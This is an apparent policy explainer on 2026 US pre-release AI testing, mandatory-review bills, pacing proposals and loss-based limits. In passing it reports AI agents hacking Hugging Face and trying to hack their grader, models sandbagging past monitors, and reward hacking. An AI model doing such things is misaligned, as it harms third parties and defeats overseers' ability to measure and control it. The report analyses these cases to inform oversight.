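The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had required the agencies to design the framework with developers. Yet according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details shortly before a White House briefing planned for August 4.

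The White House will share the details of its framework for testing AI models only with companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework is expected to set the rules for government access, including confidentiality and protection against leaks by insiders. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown.

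It is unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share unreleased models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested American models before release, and a ban on sharing would exclude one of the few public bodies with experience of this work.

The public also learned less about the government's own tests. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders can read China's standard for chatbots, including the number of test questions, but not the American equivalent.

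### What happened to later models

The release dates of later models leave room for a government review, but they don't show how long one took.

By August 8 OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. It released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated at that level, on September 3, at least 26 days after the warning and nearly the full window in the order. But the company was also strengthening its own defences during that time. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks after two models under test were involved in the breach of Hugging Face. The company then limited the use of Astra even by its own staff until the model had passed alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

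OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. These results helped customers and officials see how far the model had advanced, but it was OpenAI's leadership that judged the safeguards good enough for release.

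Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable. On September 22 it corrected results from a health test that it had set up wrongly. These changes show that the developer itself had not finished checking its evidence when Astra went on sale, though neither suggests that the release was a mistake.

Later that month, OpenAI pulled another model release after security worries, and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026).

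Google began a staged release of Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, giving it to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and withholding it from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). If the government had used its full 30 days, its access would have begun on August 31. Google described its safety work publicly on October 13 in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

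Because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on November 9, any government review had to take place before that date.

### How much time outside testers get

Testing time before release has shrunk since the early frontier models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of newer OpenAI models had only days. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, after a 30-day review would have ended.

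Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one developer gave any outside evaluator before a release that autumn was between two and three weeks. The developer used at least nine testing groups, each with its own subject. METR tested for the ability to automate AI research, spread without permission and sabotage work. CAISI and the UK AISI covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also tested the safeguards. Since the groups can work in parallel, adding another need not delay the release, but it doesn't give any group more time to follow up a surprising result.

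When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it noted that it had done the work in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model. Evaluators who run out of time therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Testers need more time as safeguards improve and as models take on longer tasks. The UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to turn newly discovered flaws into a working attack on a hardened operating system. A tester who stopped each attempt after an hour or two could have concluded that the model could not do it.

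Longer reviews would not solve every problem. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without the company's monitors catching it. An evaluator with ordinary access could test such a model for months and still record a low score. Testers would need to see the model's reasoning or inner workings, so the kind of access they have can matter more than how long they have it.

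Some testing can also wait until after release. In July 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and used that access to learn how the system was built. According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts attacked the product after its release. Testing after release works when the developer can fix a flaw quickly and the damage in the meantime would be small. For a model at Astra's level, the most serious tests have to happen before release.

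The order's 30 days are therefore an improvement on what outside testers got in 2025, provided that the government uses them for testing and has its tests ready at the start. A small update to a familiar model may need a few days of testing, but the first model at a new level of danger could need longer than the order allows.

### Is it a licence in all but name?

On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which made an early version of the charge. The paper argues that the order set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

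Conner makes the most detailed case, arguing that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though Congress never gave it that authority. He says OpenAI accepted the limited preview because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a government request was enough without a legal order. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, had already warned that developers might feel obliged to take part because staying out could harm their reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds.

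For June and July, the evidence supports Conner on the main point. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and OpenAI postponed a launch it was legally free to make. Both companies behaved as though they needed government approval. The later releases are weaker evidence, because their dates are equally consistent with willing cooperation.

Conner goes too far when he describes the export controls as punishment for refusing a request. The reported reason was a jailbreak in a model already on sale, and he accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His suspicion has a basis, because in a separate conflict the Defense Department has been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But a political motive and a real security problem can both be present, and outsiders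 can't tell how much each contributed without knowing the government's reasons.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to how fast the danger was growing. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the timeline for AI's cyber risks "is not years, it is months". By early August Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A law could easily have come too late. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

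These incidents support quick action, but they are a weaker argument for this review. The models broke out during testing, when the 30-day window before release might not have begun. Officials would have needed earlier access, or rules on how developers test their models.

Some secrecy is also justified. Publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass them, and a list of the attacks that officials fear most would help criminals. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the administration is free to publish the rest of the framework, such as who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object. The FDA keeps much of a drug application confidential, but its target dates are public. Keeping the procedure secret does not protect the tests, and it makes favouritism harder to detect.

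Critics on the right share this concern. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are, or the reasoning behind any result. The Next Web notes that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge thresholds they are not allowed to see. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public might never find out if it did.

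Smaller AI developers fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that attended the August briefing can plan their next releases around the framework, while those that weren't invited have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what they would be agreeing to. The partner phase gives some customers a similar advantage, because a security company with early access can improve its products before its rivals do.

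So far the reviews have directly burdened the largest developers, which made both of the models held back in June. A small company with a weaker model may never reach the threshold. If it did build a model good enough to be covered, it would face the same delay with less money to survive it. Publishing the review procedure would remove much of this disadvantage without revealing any of the tests.

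Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. He asks Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses what it has done and that courts can review the decision. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the subject. Courts may become involved before Congress acts. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who expects the central dispute to be whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the creation and use of frontier models. If courts rule that it does, even a short compulsory delay would be much harder to defend.

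## Proposals for mandatory review and for limits on the pace of AI development

The American reviews of 2026 depended on companies' goodwill and officials' discretion, and by autumn people on several sides wanted firmer rules. Some proposals would require pre-release review by law. Others would limit the pace of AI development, which would also affect models that are never released to the public.

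### Testing on the aviation model

Anthropic used to ask governments mainly for transparency, and supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that lawmakers acting earlier would have had to guess what form the dangers would take, and could have burdened companies while missing the real risks. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking convinced him that the risks had arrived.

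Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This body could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only because of those four dangers. The law would include protections against political favouritism.

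Amodei's list sets no time limit for the tests and doesn't make clear whether a developer may release a model if the government hasn't acted. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves it, and a similar rule for AI would keep a model off the market until the government approved it. But Amodei describes the government's role as a power to block, which could mean that a developer may release a tested model unless officials block it.

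### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not deploy an advanced model unless it took part and handed over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

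| | Amodei's June proposal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Reviewer | A government agency or authorised private testers | Department of Energy |
| Power over release | The government may block or reverse it | No release without taking part |
| Deadline for each review | None given | None |
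| Default on expiry | None given | None |
| Status in December 2026 | A company's proposal | Not passed |

The act is weaker than it looks because developers must take part before releasing a model but don't need a good result. A developer whose model did badly could still sell it unless the government found another law to stop the sale. The act also has the same trigger as California's law, so it would miss the same efficient models.

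Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Supporters of strict rules would therefore risk losing the reporting duties in California and New York in exchange for a federal power that officials might seldom use.

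None of these efforts got far. On September 15, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce another bill, which would require a "kill switch" for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the competing bills. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the bipartisan negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

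Sponsors also tried a faster procedure, in which the Senate passes a bill without a debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. On September 29 one senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory review. Republicans blocked two AI safety bills this way during the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat whose bill met a Republican objection, promised to keep pushing it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). After an objection, a bill can still pass through the ordinary procedure, which usually takes 60 votes and weeks of the Senate's time. Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors must start again.

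### Prior approval and free speech

A law that did pass would face a constitutional challenge. American courts presume that a "prior restraint", a rule that forbids publication until an official approves it, is invalid. Opponents of mandatory review argue that because a model consists of code and produces text, requiring a government licence for it is a form of censorship.

Objections to mandatory review have some legal precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling.

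Defenders of review reply that code also does things. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same reasoning fits a model that can break into a hospital's network, but it fits less well if officials also judge a model's opinions, as they do in China. A law limited to four dangers, as Amodei proposes, would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech.

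Even if models are speech, the government may be able to review them under strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor must, within a brief, fixed period, either issue the licence or go to court to justify a refusal. The censor has the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly.

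If courts applied *Freedman* to AI, they would in effect decide what happens when a review deadline passes. The developer could release the model unless the government had gone to court. That would protect companies from the open-ended uncertainty that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June. It would also make the agency's staffing critical, because a model too complex to test in time would go on sale.

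### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September, Amodei went beyond review in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Review applies to a finished model, but he had come to worry about how fast developers build the next one.

Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that if this continues unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage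 could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei saw no point in the pause that people called for in 2023. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

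This argument is convincing about 2023 but less certain about the future. The bacteria comparison might apply again if models in 2028 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023. Lessons about how a training method leads to cheating may well carry over to stronger models, but a monitor that catches today's models may not catch their successors. The value of a delay also depends on how companies use it, and a developer that spent the year preparing a bigger training run would do little to improve safety.

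Amodei doesn't want to halt training. In his plan, companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
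- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The embedded evaluator closes a gap in every AI review system described so far, since those systems mostly start when a model is nearly ready for release. An evaluator working inside the company can see a dangerous model earlier, while engineers are still using it to build the next one.

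In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already begun to do. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

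### How a waiting period could slow self-improvement

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would have to interrupt a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei's proposal concerns a period after a new model finishes training, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A pause at that point could be effective.

Suppose a company takes 76 days to produce a new model, Anthropic's average in 2026, and each model doubles the speed of the research behind the next. The second model then takes 38 days, the third 19 and the fourth 9.5. The total stays below 152 days however many models follow, so in theory the company could produce any number of generations in five months. In practice, experiments and chip supplies would slow it down long before that.

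Now suppose that the company must wait 30 days before it uses each new model for AI research, and that its research stops while it waits. The intervals between models become 106, 68, 49 and 39.5 days, and never fall below 30. The company produces seven models in the first year and at most about 12 a year after that. If AI did not speed up research at all, the same rule would reduce output from almost five models a year to between three and four. A fixed wait therefore has little effect when progress is slow, but becomes the main constraint when progress is very fast.

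The wait would slow development less in practice, because engineers would keep working with the older model while the new one was idle. The rule also limits the number of generations but not the size of each improvement, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps. People who want to pace development have therefore started looking for ways to measure capability itself.

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

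On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen. A probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

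Perplexity converts the loss into a number of equally likely choices. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 would correspond to about 2.

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives reasons for caution. OpenAI admits that the sample of text was small, the company changed how it divides text into tokens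 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, and a sevenfold change would be a lot for such flaws to explain.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. The loss would take eight years to fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.70 at the old rate, and less than 14 months at the new one.

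Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. He also wants shared rules for evaluating such models to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models, including inside the company.

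Unlike a review with a deadline, such a limit has no set end date. It lasts until researchers solve a stated problem, so its length depends on how hard the problem is and who decides that they have solved it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say who would make that decision.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Dividing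 by words or characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test text.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he objected to a limit based on loss alone, because loss doesn't measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, reinforcement learning. He supported the point with scores from an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists.

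| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. OpenAI's longer record also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Such a limit would probably have more effect today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

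Kaplan also objects that a company could manipulate the figure. At almost no cost, it could change how it trains or tests a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see what it can really do.

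A limit could also make development more dangerous. If companies could not improve the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. For example, a badly designed practice task can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

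Anthropic also warns that developers could use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. If a company keeps discovering improvements that it is not allowed to use, it could apply them all at once when the limit ends, or a rival could steal them.

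Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal because it would delay some progress and give developers a first standard to improve. Their view seems right if the limit has an outside judge and uses measures in addition to loss. It is hard to defend if the limit uses loss alone, because they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

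Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but researchers can test for evasion only once a capable model exists, whereas they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability.

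### How much AI speeds up AI research

The third of Kaplan's measures matters most for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside check was valuable.

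METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but said other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

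When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If both companies got the same one-time boost at different dates, Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence of self-improvement.

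That explanation fits the public scores well, and METR's doubts about late 2025 are consistent with it. METR also had evidence that outsiders lack, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But Anthropic redacted much of that evidence, saying it could help other developers advance faster. The public can't settle the dispute with the evidence that remains, so a speed limit based on such figures would need a referee who could see all the evidence and act on it.

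*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would require companies to tell the government what part AI plays in developing new models.

### What companies have agreed to

The only joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all three.

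The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but an auditor who visits once a year might satisfy it. None of the layers limits how fast a company may advance or sets any dates. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

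Some companies went further on their own. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Unlike the accord, these pledges directly affected the pace of development, but the companies can end them at any time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain traits that could lead to it. Unlike pacing, it would not allow developers to build these systems after any amount of testing. The Act would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority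 for the next Congress. That would be closer to the position of Amodei, who also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though through a speed limit.

### Should AI companies police themselves?

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay within days. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects the company to revise any commitment that gets in its way.

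Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay an AI evaluator. Junior staff at Anthropic can earn about $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid that much by the company's funders would hardly be independent, and many of those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at the company they are judging. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

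Events on the day of the accord gave this argument some support. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't protect the public if managers are free to ignore its warnings.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test of Karpf's concerns so far, and the results are mixed. METR took no payment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured auditor would have had reason to leave that out. But Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public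 information from the report. METR described the important omissions in general terms, but readers can't check the evidence itself.

Karpf's objection is therefore strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against the law Amodei now proposes. A statute could give evaluators a right of access that no company could withdraw, let them report to a regulator without the company's permission, and pay them from a compulsory fee, much as the NRC and the FDA pay their reviewers. The Boeing employees who spotted problems with MCAS lacked a clear route to their regulator, the FAA, and such a statute would give AI evaluators a clear route to theirs. Karpf would also rely on existing law, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

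### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to slow AI development could be breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Under the act, the Justice Department sued the large carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled and promised to stop.

A good motive is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the association could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among AI developers to delay models for safety reasons would get the same answer.

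Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow, because companies could also use it to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not be making an agreement with each other. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal has each company adopt the common limits individually. Independent pledges are legally safer than a contract, although a court could still infer an agreement if the companies had discussed the pledges first.

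### China and verification

Opponents of pacing most often argue that China would not slow down. Their argument depends on the size of the American lead and how quickly a slowdown would shrink it. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese developers continue as before. The gap would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after a year. If American developers slowed by a quarter instead, the lead would last two years, which is the upper end of the extra time that Amodei hopes for.

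Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did, because they learn from American models and research, though how much they depend on these is uncertain. But if American companies kept discovering improvements they were not allowed to use, spies would have more to steal.

Amodei's answer is to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would protect the American lead while companies use part of it to work on safety. The restrictions make his third step harder, because the United States would be asking China to accept limits on AI while denying it the means to compete. But they could also give China a reason to negotiate. In September the White House moved towards setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can reduce the danger from an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

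A limit on the pace of AI development would be difficult to verify even between friendly countries. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the count doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers could easily falsify loss and capability scores if inspectors had no access to the model. China's registration system would not help, because its officials examine public services and not internal research. Embedded evaluators could get access to models in democratic countries, but the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their leading AI companies. For the near future, an American limit would therefore have to make sense even if nobody could confirm that China had adopted one.

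### The cost in lost benefits

Slowing AI would also delay any benefits it would bring, an objection Amodei raises to his own position. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even one year would mean that many people die who could have been cured.

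He replies that progress would still seem fast under his plan, and that a disaster could do far more harm than the delay. He also wants to shorten the delays that come after a discovery. In the June essay, he says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through testing and approval, and he asks regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and to reduce the number of patients in trials. If those changes saved a year, they could offset a year of slower AI development for the medicines concerned, but they would not speed up discoveries that only a stronger model could make.

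## How to weigh the cost of delay against the harm avoided

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one. A longer review makes harmful releases rarer, but people also wait longer for products that would help them.

Harmful approvals are much easier to see than harmful delays. If a new medicine damages patients' hearts, doctors report the cases, lawyers find the victims, and Congress questions the officials responsible. If the FDA takes an unnecessary year to review a good medicine, some patients die who would have lived, but their families can't know that the medicine would have saved them. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious.

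The imbalance may be smaller with AI. Users notice at once when a company postpones a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and the company complains in public. Some harms from AI, such as a fraud planned with a chatbot's help, may never be traceable to one model.

### Putting numbers on both mistakes for drugs

A useless drug sometimes looks effective in a trial by chance, and regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent risk of approving it for this reason. A laxer standard would let through more useless drugs but reject fewer good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which standard would harm patients least for each of 25 deadly diseases.

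An earlier version of the method, in Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), measures harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The side effects of a useless drug do 0.07 of harm to each patient. Rejecting a good drug does each patient as much harm as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The calculation also includes harm from delay, because every extra patient in a trial postpones the drug for everyone else. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial size is 1,027 patients in each group, and the delay from a trial that size does about 4 percent as much harm as rejecting a good drug would.

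In the final version, the best standard for pancreatic cancer accepts a risk of 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual level, while the best standard for prostate cancer accepts only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. By this measure, a single standard for all diseases is far too strict for some and too lax for others.

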